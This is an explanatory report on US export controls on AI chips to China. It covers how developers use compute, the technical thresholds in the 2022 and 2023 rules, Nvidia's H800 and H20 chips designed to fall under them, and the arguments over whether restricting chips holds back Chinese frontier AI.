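# Do chip limits constrain frontier AI? What US export controls on China did and did not achieve

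## Computing power, AI chips and the law that controls them

US export controls on AI chips limit which processors, and which tools for making them, companies may sell to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls, issued the first broad set in October 2022. The United States has since tightened the limits on chips, loosened some of them, extended controls to the fast memory that AI chips need and, in November 2026, added limits on renting chips in other countries. The policy is based on the premise that a developer with less computing power will build weaker AI models. Analysts disagree about how far that is true of China's best developers, and the answer depends on what developers do with chips, what goes into a chip, and what the law allows the US government to forbid.

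### What developers do with computing power

"Compute" is the processing capacity used to train, test and run AI models. Developers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, and measure a chip's speed in operations per second. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, takes so many operations that thousands of specialised chips must work together for weeks or months.

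The best-known use of compute is the final training run, which produces the model that a company releases. In the run's main stage, called pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word or word fragment in a very large body of text. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI progress, estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days.

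Many runs are far smaller, and their cost is easy to work out. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) divides the operations in a run by the number a chip actually performs in an hour, then multiplies the resulting chip-hours by an hourly rent. The H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, peaks at just under 10¹⁵ operations per second, but a chip in training might achieve a quarter of its peak because it spends much of its time waiting for data. At that rate, a run of 3 × 10²⁴ operations would need about 3.4 million chip-hours. Ten thousand chips would finish it in two weeks, and at $2 per chip-hour the rent would be less than $7 million.

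A company that can afford such a run may still be badly short of chips, because most of its development compute goes to other work. Denain and Wu compared three companies' total spending on compute for research and development (R&D) with the cost of the final training runs for their released models. Final runs took 9.6% of the total at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, generating artificial training data and models that the companies never released. Z.ai and MiniMax are Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, against $216 million at Z.ai and $141 million at MiniMax over periods of about a year, so the pattern appears at very different scales.

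These shares are rough. A single video model accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost, and without that model's family the company's share drops to around 12%. The shares also measure spending, and because experiments leave chips idle more often than long training runs do, their share of the computation would be somewhat lower.

Experiments take so much compute because a technique that improves a small model may do nothing for a large one, and researchers can find out only by testing it on a large model. Epoch AI cites this as a reason why labs with plenty of compute have an advantage in inventing efficient methods as well as in running big models. A lab with few chips tests fewer ideas, on smaller models, and learns later which of them work. It may be able to skip some experiments by copying what the leaders have already found. MiniMax's higher share fits that explanation,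 but Z.ai's does not, and Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion from three companies.

Reinforcement learning (RL) also takes a growing amount of compute. In RL, a model attempts a task, such as solving a mathematics problem or writing software, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes 2018 to 2023 as a period of ever larger pre-training, which OpenAI scaled up by a factor of a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4. Developers have since shifted towards large amounts of RL on top of a pre-trained model. Kourabi and Patel (2026), writing for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, attribute major recent gains in capability to this shift. RL uses chips inefficiently because the model has to write out every attempt before training can learn from it, and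 writing text leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. Company accounts don't list RL separately. Denain and Wu count it as part of the final run if it shaped a released model, and as experiments otherwise.

Running a finished model to answer users' requests, called inference, uses the same chips as developing one. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, well below its R&D bill. In 2025 the two were roughly equal, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic leans more towards research. Its compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.95 billion, of which serving customers took at most 27% and training, research and internal use took at least 66%, according to calculations in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Anthropic treats its chips as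 one shared pool and reports that customers have consistently wanted more than the pool could supply. When chips are this scarce, serving more customers leaves fewer for experiments, so a developer whose model becomes popular feels the shortage more.

### What is in an AI chip

An AI chip is a package of several pieces of silicon. The processor die, also called the logic die, is the piece that does the arithmetic. Manufacturers cannot make a die much larger than about 850 square millimetres, so designers who want more computing power put several processor dies side by side. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed the H100's Hopper generation, joins two processor dies.

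High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies, sits beside the processor. To produce each new word fragment, a chip has to read the model's parameters and its stored record of the conversation from memory. The chip's arithmetic units are idle while they wait for this data, so slow memory can make a chip slow even if its processor is fast. The processor and memory both rest on an interposer, usually a thin slab of silicon, whose thousands of short copper connections carry far more data than the tracks of a circuit board could. Engineers call joining these pieces advanced packaging, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does it for Nvidia with a process named CoWoS.

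Large models need many chips at once, so the links between packages matter too. Nvidia sells a rack of 72 Blackwell chips in which each chip can send 900 gigabytes per second to the others. Outside the rack, the rate drops to 100 gigabytes per second. In a study of the plans of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, Epoch AI describes a system that links 384 of the company's Ascend chips at 400 gigabytes per second each, using more chips to make up for some of the weakness of each one.

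Very few firms can carry out each step of production:

| Step | Main firms outside China | Main firm in China |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia; also Google, Amazon and AMD | Huawei |
| Processor fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | CXMT |
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | None in commercial production |

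Nvidia designs its chips but does not manufacture them. The memory makers ship HBM to TSMC, which fabricates the processor dies and assembles the package. HBM is the most expensive component, and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) calls it perhaps the tightest limit on world production in late 2025. ASML's EUV machines print the finest features on the silicon. SMIC cannot buy them, so it makes fine patterns in several passes on an older type of machine, which is slower, more expensive and more likely to cause defects. CXMT is only beginning to make HBM in quantity. Because production is so concentrated, a US rule that binds half a dozen companies in friendly countries can affect almost every advanced AI chip in the world.

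### Counting chips in H100-equivalents

Counting chips is misleading when one chip does many times the work of another, so analysts convert stocks of different chips into H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI work, by that of the H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. Huawei's Ascend 950DT peaks at about 1 quadrillion such operations per second and the H100 at about 2 quadrillion, so 100,000 of the Huawei chips count as about 50,000 H100e. US regulations use a closely related score, total processing performance, which usually gives similar ratios.

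The unit measures theoretical arithmetic speed and leaves out memory. Huawei's Ascend 950PR and 950DT have the same processor die, so they count as the same fraction of an H100. But the 950PR's memory delivers 1.6 terabytes per second, compared with 4 for the 950DT, so the 950PR is much slower on work that depends on memory speed.

The same omission affects comparisons over time. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) proposed an index that includes memory and communication between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that, by this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity in 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. The index rates a GB300, one of the later Blackwell chips, at eight times an H200, the last major Hopper chip, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*,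 2026). The GB300's lead in peak arithmetic is much smaller. But in a check with the Chinese model Kimi K3, the GB300 handled about half the work that the index predicted.

Neither measure accounts for software. Epoch AI's study of Huawei notes that the choice of software for running a model can change its speed more than tenfold on identical hardware. Huawei's programming tools are much less mature than Nvidia's, so a total in H100e probably overstates what a stock of Ascend chips can do in practice.

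### The legal tools

The controls are part of the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers. These regulations cover "dual-use" goods, software and technology, which have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Control List describes the items by their technical characteristics. Whether a seller needs a licence depends on the item, destination, recipient and intended use. Since October 2022, companies have needed a licence to send China any AI chip above set performance limits.

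A licence requirement can still allow exports. BIS can review applications with a presumption of refusal or decide case by case, so an administration can change course without rewriting the rule. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the US government approved sales to China of Nvidia's H20 and a comparable AMD chip in August 2025, on terms that gave it 15% of the proceeds.

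The Entity List names organisations that may not receive controlled goods without a licence, including Huawei and SMIC. The Congressional Research Service pointed out in September 2025 that a listing covered only parts of a company and the subsidiaries it named. Huawei sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium in 2020. BIS did not list Honor, which resumed working with American suppliers. CXMT was also not on the list in September 2025 and could buy American chipmaking equipment.

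Both tools can reach a chip that a Taiwanese company makes in Taiwan mainly because of the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, BIS treats a foreign-made item as subject to US law if its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment, as nearly every advanced chip factory does. In 2020 BIS expanded the rule to cover chips that any firm made for Huawei with such technology, and in 2024 it expanded the rule again to cover South Korean memory makers. Enforcement is still limited, because a seller's liability often depends on what it knew about the final user and BIS has had difficulty inspecting buyers in China.

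### From military use to frontier AI

BIS cited military modernisation and human rights abuses when it announced the October 2022 controls. It argued that China was using advanced computing to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its own people. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, had set out a broader aim in September 2022. He called for the largest possible lead in certain technologies, including advanced chips, whereas earlier policy had been to stay a couple of generations ahead.

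The broader aim became more explicit. In January 2025 BIS issued a rule on the worldwide spread of AI chips that also restricted China's access to the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the most advanced closed American models. The second Trump administration rescinded the rule within months, but a control on the models themselves is hard to explain except as a policy about frontier AI. The Congressional Research Service now lists slowing China's development of competitive capabilities as one purpose of the controls, alongside concern about military use. Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, went further in *Securing the AGI Laurel*, arguing that the controls are about advanced AI and only incidentally about semiconductors.

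Whether the controls succeed depends on which purpose they are judged against. An army can sort satellite images and a police force can run face recognition with models well below the frontier and modest numbers of chips. The controls could therefore hold back China's leading AI companies while doing little to limit the uses that BIS named in 2022.

### Three questions that are often run together

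Harithas also complained that commentators praise the controls one month and condemn them the next because they have no agreed measure of success. This happens partly because a verdict on the controls combines several claims that need different evidence.

The evidence on whether the controls reduced China's compute comes from shipments, smuggling estimates, rental contracts and factory output. The right comparison is between the chips Chinese companies have and the chips they would have had without the controls, because China's stock can grow every year and still be much smaller than it would otherwise have been.

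A country may lose chips without its best models suffering in proportion if its developers use the remaining chips more efficiently or learn from foreign models. The distribution of chips also matters. Harithas argues that national totals are the wrong figure to watch because China needs only enough chips in one place for one laboratory to keep up. That argument is strongest for the final training run and weaker for experiments and serving users, which continue to require chips after the run has ended.

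American firms lost sales because of the export controls, Chinese firms gained a reason to buy from domestic suppliers, and Beijing retaliated by limiting its own exports of gallium, germanium and rare earth magnets. Whether any delay the controls caused outweighs these harms depends on what the United States does with the time and on how dangerous one thinks a Chinese lead would be. People who agree on every figure for chips and models can therefore still disagree about whether the controls were worthwhile.

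## The chip limits of 2022 and 2023, and the chips built to fit them

How much computing power the controls kept from China depends first on which chips they covered. BIS set numerical limits instead of listing products, so what Nvidia could sell depended on what BIS measured and where it set the limits.

### The test of October 2022

The chip limits in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) took effect on 21 October 2022. They covered a chip only if it both had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions but not traffic to memory.

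To get the score, an exporter multiplies the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations. BIS later named this score total processing performance (TPP). The exporter starts with the highest speed the manufacturer advertises. Manufacturers often advertise speeds for "sparse" data, where the chip can skip zeros, but BIS counts only the speed for dense data, where it skips nothing.

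Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the H100 with sparsity. Without sparsity, the figure is half that, 1,979 trillion, and multiplying it by the 8-bit length gives a TPP of 15,832, more than three times the limit. The 16-bit figures give the same TPP. The server version exchanges data at 900 gigabytes per second, so it also met the bandwidth condition. BIS reviewed most license applications for China with a presumption of denial, which in practice closed the legal market to the H100.

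A bandwidth condition makes sense for a policy aimed at large systems, because the thousands of chips in a training run must constantly exchange results. But the control covered only chips that met both conditions, so a designer could avoid it by making a chip that failed either one.

### The A800 and H800

Nvidia reduced the bandwidth of the links on its A100 and H100 and sold these versions to China as the A800 and H800. The Congressional Research Service gives their link speed as 400 gigabytes per second. TechPowerUp (2023) reported 300 for the H800, compared with 600 for the plug-in card version of the H100. Either speed put the H800 outside the rule, and Nvidia told Reuters that the 800 series was "fully compliant".

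The rest of the processor barely changed. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes the chips inside the A800 and H800 as basically identical to those in the A100 and H100. In its H800 buyer's guide, Lenovo Press lists 80 billion transistors and calls the product "the world's most advanced chip ever built". The H800's TPP was 15,832, the same as the H100's.

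A single H800 could therefore do the same AI work as a single H100. It was slower only when chips had to wait for data from each other, and engineers can avoid part of that delay by having chips compute while data is in transit. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained on H800s and wrote software to offset their slower links. In 2023, BIS concluded that some chips outside its 2022 limits offered nearly comparable capability for training AI models.

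Del Sozzo and colleagues note that Nvidia also cut the H800's speed in 64-bit arithmetic, a high-precision format that AI training hardly uses but that physical simulations, including weapons simulations, often need. The chip limits did not require this cut, because a chip's TPP comes from whichever format gives the highest score. A separate control on supercomputers may explain it. BIS defines a supercomputer partly by its 64-bit speed, and about 1,500 H100s in a single hall would have met that definition. Switching to the H800 may therefore have hurt the weapons laboratories that BIS had in mind in 2022 more than it hurt AI companies.

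### The test of October 2023

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rewrote the limits. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) kept the processing limit of 4,800 but made it sufficient on its own to restrict a chip, so slowing a chip's links no longer made it legal to sell. BIS told one commenter that it was retaining the bandwidth measure, but the new limits contain no bandwidth test, and the National Law Review told exporters that BIS had removed it.

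BIS also anticipated that a buyer who could not get one powerful chip might link several smaller ones together, so it added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the processor die in square millimetres. If a designer split the H100, whose die measures 814 square millimetres, into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958, below the limit of 4,800. But each would also have a quarter of the area, so its density would still be about 19.4, the same as the H100's. BIS restricts any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of 5.92 or more. The designer would have to split the H100 into ten pieces to get each one's TPP below 1,600, and the buyer would then have to link ten times as many chips.

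For chips of moderate power, BIS created a lighter procedure. The seller notifies BIS before exporting to China, and the government has 25 days to object. The limits for data-centre chips are as follows:

| TPP | Performance density | Requirement for sale to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
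| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS |

Chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as those in gaming cards, are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800. Above that, exporters need only give advance notice.

The 2023 rule also required a licence to sell restricted chips anywhere in the world to a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS cited reports that Chinese companies were buying the chips through foreign subsidiaries and running them in data centres outside China. The rule also extended the licence requirement from China and Macau to several dozen other countries where BIS saw a risk of diversion, though BIS promised to approve most applications from buyers there without a parent in an arms-embargoed country. Chinese companies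 could still rent chips owned by foreign companies. BIS asked cloud providers for comments on that practice but did not restrict it.

### The H20

Nvidia announced three more chips for China in November 2023, the month the new rule took effect. The most powerful was the H20, which the Congressional Research Service describes as a modified H100 with fewer cores, the units that do the arithmetic. The figures in Del Sozzo and colleagues' study imply that the H20 has a TPP of about 2,370, just below the threshold of 2,400 at which a chip of its density would have required advance notice.

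The H20 also had to stay below a density of 3.2, because its TPP was above 1,600. BIS counts the whole area of the die, including any part the manufacturer has switched off, so a chip with a TPP of 2,370 needs a die of at least 740 square millimetres. Few chips are that large, but the H100's die is, and its density falls to 2.9 when most of its arithmetic capacity is removed. A smaller and cheaper die with the same speed would have required notice to BIS.

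The table compares the H20 with the H100, H800 and H200. The H200 is a later Hopper chip, which Nvidia advertises as having the same arithmetic speed as the H100 and much faster memory.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory speed (TB/s) | October 2022 limits | October 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3.35 | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3.35 | No licence | Licence |
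| H20 | about 2,370 | 2.9 | 900 | 4.0 | No licence | No licence |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 4.8 | Licence | Licence |

The H20 was 85% slower than the H100 at arithmetic, but it had faster memory and the same links to other chips. Neither the 2022 rule nor the 2023 rule limited the speed of the memory inside a finished AI chip. The December 2024 controls on high-bandwidth memory did not change this, because they exempted memory already packaged with a processor.

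How the H20 compares with the H100 depends on the task. To generate one word fragment for one user, a chip reads each of the model's parameters from memory and performs about two operations with it, a multiplication and an addition. If each parameter takes up one byte, that is about two operations per byte. In the time it takes to read a byte, an H100 can perform about 590 operations and an H20 about 74. Memory speed is therefore the limit for both chips, and the H20 finishes first because its memory is about 20% faster.

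Serving many users together helps the H100, because a chip can read a parameter once and use it for all of them. By this simplified calculation, the H100 overtakes the H20 at about 44 simultaneous users. The real figure is usually higher, because the chip must also read the stored record of each user's conversation.

In pre-training, a chip processes thousands of word fragments at a time, so arithmetic speed becomes the limit. One H100 then does the work of nearly seven H20s. A run of 3 × 10²⁴ operations would take two weeks on 10,000 H800s and more than three months on 10,000 H20s, if both chips achieved the same share of their peak speed.

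The H20 is therefore better suited to running models than to pre-training them. In 2023, a regulator worried mainly about large training runs might have accepted this. It became less reassuring as developers turned to reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own attempts at a task, because generating those attempts means running the model, which the H20 does well.

### What buyers gained from the delays

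The A800 and H800 designs were legal for almost 13 months, from 21 October 2022 to 17 November 2023, when BIS's new limits formally took effect. The H800 was on sale for only part of that time, and TechPowerUp reported its arrival in March 2023. Nvidia had to stop sales slightly earlier than 17 November because the US government told it in late October 2023 to comply at once. The H20 was free of any licence requirement for longer, from its announcement in November 2023 until April 2025.

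When some companies asked for more time to prepare for the 2022 rule, BIS replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire important chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers. The same reasoning applies to chips, but BIS took about twice that long to close the gap in its 2022 chip limits.

Nvidia's accounts give a rough upper limit on what Chinese companies spent on its chips towards the end of that period. Nvidia (2023) reported data-centre revenue of $14.51 billion for the quarter to 29 October 2023, 41% more than in the previous quarter. China had accounted for as much as a quarter of this revenue, according to Fortune (2024). At that share, Chinese customers spent about $3.6 billion in the quarter and $6.2 billion in the six months to the end of October. These sums include networking equipment and other products, so they overstate spending on the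 A800 and H800. They also do not show how many chips buyers used immediately and how many they stored.

Chinese companies had reason to buy early. The Congressional Research Service points out that BIS takes time to develop a control, and that signs of a coming rule give buyers a chance to stockpile. China had also required Nvidia, as a condition of an antitrust approval in 2020, to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its chips.

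Nvidia's *Q4FY24 CFO Commentary* reported that data-centre sales to China "declined significantly" in the quarter to January 2024 because of the 2023 rule's licence requirements. China's share of data-centre revenue fell to a mid-single-digit percentage, and Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, expected about the same in the following quarter. Five per cent of the October quarter's data-centre revenue would have been about $0.7 billion.

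But the new limits applied only to new sales, and the H800s already in China continued to work. Each H800 counts as one H100-equivalent, because that unit doesn't include link speed, which Nvidia had reduced. An H20 counts as about 0.15. At equal monthly volumes, one month of H800 sales could therefore add as much to China's measured computing power as more than six months of H20 sales.

### The gap that the limits imply

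Del Sozzo and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated how far the rules hold back the best chip that China can legally buy. Using a set of 102 Nvidia data-centre chips, they compared the highest TPP that each version of the rules would allow with that of the B300, the most powerful chip in the set. The B300 has 3.54 times the TPP of the best chip permitted under the 2022 limits, and 23.6 times that of the best chip permitted under the rules of January 2025, which kept the 2023 limits on processors.

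The gap returned to 3.54 when the United States approved sales of the H200 in December 2025. As the table above shows, the H200 has the same TPP as the H800, the best chip that the 2022 limits would allow. On this measure, the approval undid everything the 2023 rule had added.

Much of the 23.6-fold gap came from progress in American chips. When Nvidia announced the H20, the best chips it sold elsewhere had 6.7 times the H20's TPP. The gap then more than tripled in about two years, although BIS did not lower its limits. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips in 16-bit arithmetic has doubled about every 1.4 years, so a fixed limit falls further behind the best chips each year.

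The study's measure also overstates the gap for some kinds of work because, as the study acknowledges, it covers only arithmetic. The B300's memory, at 8 terabytes per second, is just twice as fast as the H20's. Memory speed in Nvidia's chips has doubled only about every 3.3 years, so it has fallen behind the arithmetic that depends on it for data. As this continues, memory will hold back more work, and a limit on TPP will be a poorer guide to what a chip can do.

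The gap narrows further when the chips are compared per dollar. The B300 offers 5.16 times as much TPP per dollar as the H20 and 2.57 times as much as the H200. A Chinese company with enough money, electricity and engineers could make up part of the difference by buying more H20s, though it would have to coordinate many more chips. The comparison assumes that the controls work as intended and that no other supplier sells China a comparable chip.

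### The case for numerical limits

Nvidia's H800 and H20 are often cited as proof that such limits do not work, because sellers can design chips that fall just below them. The Congressional Research Service reports that AMD also did this, and that the Chinese memory maker CXMT reportedly recalculated the features of its own chips to get below the thresholds in the October 2022 controls on chipmaking.

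Any chip limit should be expected to lead to chips built just below it, but the two limits differed in how much performance Nvidia had to remove. The H800 met the 2022 limit with no loss of speed at AI arithmetic, while the H20 had to lose most of that speed to meet the 2023 limit. The H800 shows that BIS had let the wrong property determine whether a chip was restricted. The case against the H20 is weaker because it depends on how much weight one gives to running models and to reinforcement learning.

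Numerical limits are also easy to check. An exporter can calculate TPP from a brochure, and an official can repeat the calculation without testing the chip. But companies complained that the 2022 rule did not define an "operation" and that the industry had no standard definition, so BIS wrote a more exact formula in 2023. A limit based on how fast a chip runs real AI models would be closer to what policymakers care about, but the result would vary with the model and the software, and a seller could dispute every test.

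The limits kept the best chips off the legal market. In February 2024 Kress said Nvidia had received no licences to ship restricted products to China, according to the South China Morning Post's *Tech war*. The company was shipping alternatives that did not need a licence. For about two more years, Chinese companies that wanted an H100, an H200 or one of the main Blackwell chips had to smuggle it or use it in another country.

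BIS could have covered more of what matters by setting limits on several properties and restricting any chip that exceeded even one. If meeting either of the 2022 rule's two conditions had been enough, the rule would have covered the H800 because of its arithmetic speed and the H20 because of its 900-gigabyte-per-second links. But it could also have covered many ordinary products, since chips for network equipment need fast links too, and BIS had told companies that it did not intend to control telecommunications equipment.

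The advance-notice procedure was a compromise between a fixed limit and case-by-case judgement, because it let officials examine borderline chips before they shipped. But the procedure had its own numerical limit, and Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below that too.

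## The case that limiting chips limits capability

Keeping Nvidia's best chips off China's legal market matters to the AI race only if it limits what Chinese developers can build. Defenders of the controls think it does. They argue that models become more capable as developers use more computing power, that the United States and its allies control the supply of the best AI chips, and that China cannot make enough comparable chips of its own this decade. They conclude that restricting chips and chipmaking tools gives American developers a lead.

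*China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, makes the fullest case that limiting chips limits capability. David Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, says in his 2026 testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, *AI and the American Dream*, that compute is probably "the decisive factor" in the competition with China. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, holds the same view. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain commercially from controls that worked.

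### Why fewer chips should mean weaker models

Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) illustrated the first step with hypothetical numbers. A model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Each tenfold increase in spending buys about the same improvement.

Better methods lower the cost of reaching a given level of capability, and Amodei guessed that costs were falling about fourfold a year. He argued that companies spend the savings on training more capable models instead of buying fewer chips, because those models are worth so much to them. Efficient methods also spread, so if a Chinese laboratory finds one, an American laboratory with more chips can use it too and will get more out of it.

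McGuire adds that the compute in a frontier training run has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. If leading developers also use compute four times as efficiently each year, their effective compute grows about 17-fold a year, and a rival with the same methods and a sixteenth of the compute would be roughly a year behind. Amodei's fourfold figure seems to include some gains from better hardware, which would make the delay slightly longer. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that a sixteenfold advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026). It also estimated that Chinese developers make up about half of that lead by training on the outputs of American models.

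By the same arithmetic, doubling the gap from sixteenfold to thirty-twofold would add only about three months to China's lag. Even a severe cut in China's chip supply therefore delays China only modestly while the frontier is moving this fast.

Harithas, in the CSIS paper, expects the controls' effect to grow. Training GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips, and a single frontier model could need millions by 2030. Harithas concedes that in the near term China can assemble enough smuggled, downgraded and domestic chips to match the largest American training clusters. The controls are meant to make that supply inadequate later, as frontier models require more chips.

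Amodei made a similar allowance for DeepSeek's R1, which performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 in January 2025. He argued that using reinforcement learning to train reasoning models was then so new that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought large gains, so several companies could produce good reasoning models cheaply. He expected this to end quickly as everyone spent more.

These allowances are reasonable, but they could be used to dismiss almost any Chinese success as temporary, so the premise needs a test it could fail. It would fail if developers with a small fraction of the leaders' compute kept matching them over several generations of models, without copying the leaders' outputs and after reinforcement learning had come to require a lot of compute. It would also fail if extra compute stopped improving models, because developers who were behind could then eventually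 catch up.

### Who controls the supply

McGuire argues that the American edge in AI rests on compute alone, because China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. Jordan Schneider, who runs the newsletter ChinaTalk, also singles out hardware in *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires* (Welch and Schneider, 2024), arguing that it gives democracies a better chance of a lasting advantage than data or algorithms.

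Zilan Qian, a research scholar at GovAI, disputes much of that picture in a December 2026 article for ChinaTalk. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. Chinese and American laboratories pre-train largely on the same internet text, of which only about 1.1% is in Chinese, and China's industry for the specialised data used later in training is less developed. If Qian is right, differences in staffing and data would explain some of the lag in Chinese models, so defenders of the controls could not attribute all of it to chips.

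Controlling supply also means stopping chips from reaching China by other routes. Amodei argued in 2025 that a country might hide $1 billion of illicit trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion, and that a million chips would be physically hard to smuggle. By June 2026 Feith was citing an estimate that smugglers had brought China between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The upper figure would put Amodei's expectation in doubt, although the number of physical chips could be smaller because a newer chip counts as more than one H100. The premise that the controls limit supply would be false if smuggling, foreign rental and purchases by overseas subsidiaries together gave Chinese developers about as much compute as they would have bought in an open market.

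### Whether China can make its own

McGuire compared the product plans that Nvidia and Huawei published in 2025. Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's, and by late 2027 it would be seventeen times as powerful. Two chips that Huawei planned for 2026 had lower processing scores than one it was already selling. McGuire took this as a possible sign that SMIC was struggling to make the older design and that TSMC had illicitly made most of the earlier chips.

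Huawei is responding by making more chips and linking them together. McGuire assumed that it would produce 800,000 AI chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate, and four million in 2027. Even then, the total computing power of its chips would fall from about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027, because Nvidia is also making more chips and making each one more powerful. In July 2025, Chris Miller called China "a marginal producer of AI chips" in AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* and attributed this to restrictions on chipmaking tools.

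McGuire's production forecast stops at 2027 and Huawei's published plans stop at 2028, so the claim about the whole decade extrapolates from them. Harithas gives reasons for caution. In 2022 SMIC made 7-nanometre chips, which experts had thought its older machines could not produce. Huawei was also reportedly testing its own extreme ultraviolet machine, the kind ASML cannot sell to China, and aiming for volume production in 2027. If Chinese factories began adding computing power faster than Nvidia's suppliers, the premise would be wrong. Even a smaller success might defeat the policy if most of the chips went to a single laboratory.

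The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, says Beijing wrote self-sufficiency in chips into its industrial plans in 2015, before the controls. FDD (2025) argues that the controls made this existing plan harder to carry out, in response to critics who say they drive China to build its own chip industry.

If all three premises hold, the controls make China lag, but Amodei hoped they would do more. In 2025 he expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Without those chips, China would not have such systems at first. Because AI can help build better AI, a temporary American lead might then become a lasting one. This is the most speculative part of the case. If it is right, the gap should widen as AI takes over more of the leading laboratories' research. If the gap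 stays at several months, the controls have only delayed China.

### What Chinese companies say about shortages

Defenders of the controls often quote Chinese executives, who know their own shortages better than anyone in Washington does. The best-known remark comes from Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, in a July 2024 interview with Waves, a publication of the Chinese media company 36Kr. Asked about raising capital, he said that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem" (translation from ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*).

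In the same 2024 interview, Liang also estimated that Chinese laboratories needed four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result. Liang said that weaker model design and training methods doubled the compute required, and that less efficient use of data doubled it again. Liang also thought that Chinese companies lacked confidence and did not know how to organise talented people for innovation. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Senate testimony that the CSIS adviser Gregory Allen gave in a personal capacity, also cites Liang for a two- to fourfold compute penalty, but attributes it to the chip restrictions rather than to the methods and data Liang named in the interview. A laboratory with inefficient methods does need more chips, but selling it chips would not fix those methods.

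Allen also quotes Wang Qi, a vice-president in Tencent's cloud business, who said in May 2025 that shortages of graphics cards and computing resources were "the most severe problem". Wang expected tighter American controls to widen the gap between China and the United States in the short term. Allen interprets this as a gap in AI adoption, which is different from a gap between the best models.

That same month Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the company had stockpiled chips in response to the controls and was using them for businesses that earned money, such as advertising and gaming, according to Caixin's *Tencent Pushes Forward on AI Despite U.S. Chip Curbs* (2025). By November Tencent was saying that a chip shortage limited the growth of its cloud business, because it was keeping chips for its own use. This sequence would make sense if the stockpile had delayed the effect of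 the controls. But Reuters' *Tencent's Strong Growth Constrained by AI Chip Shortage* (2025) attributes the shortage to Chinese restrictions as well as American ones.

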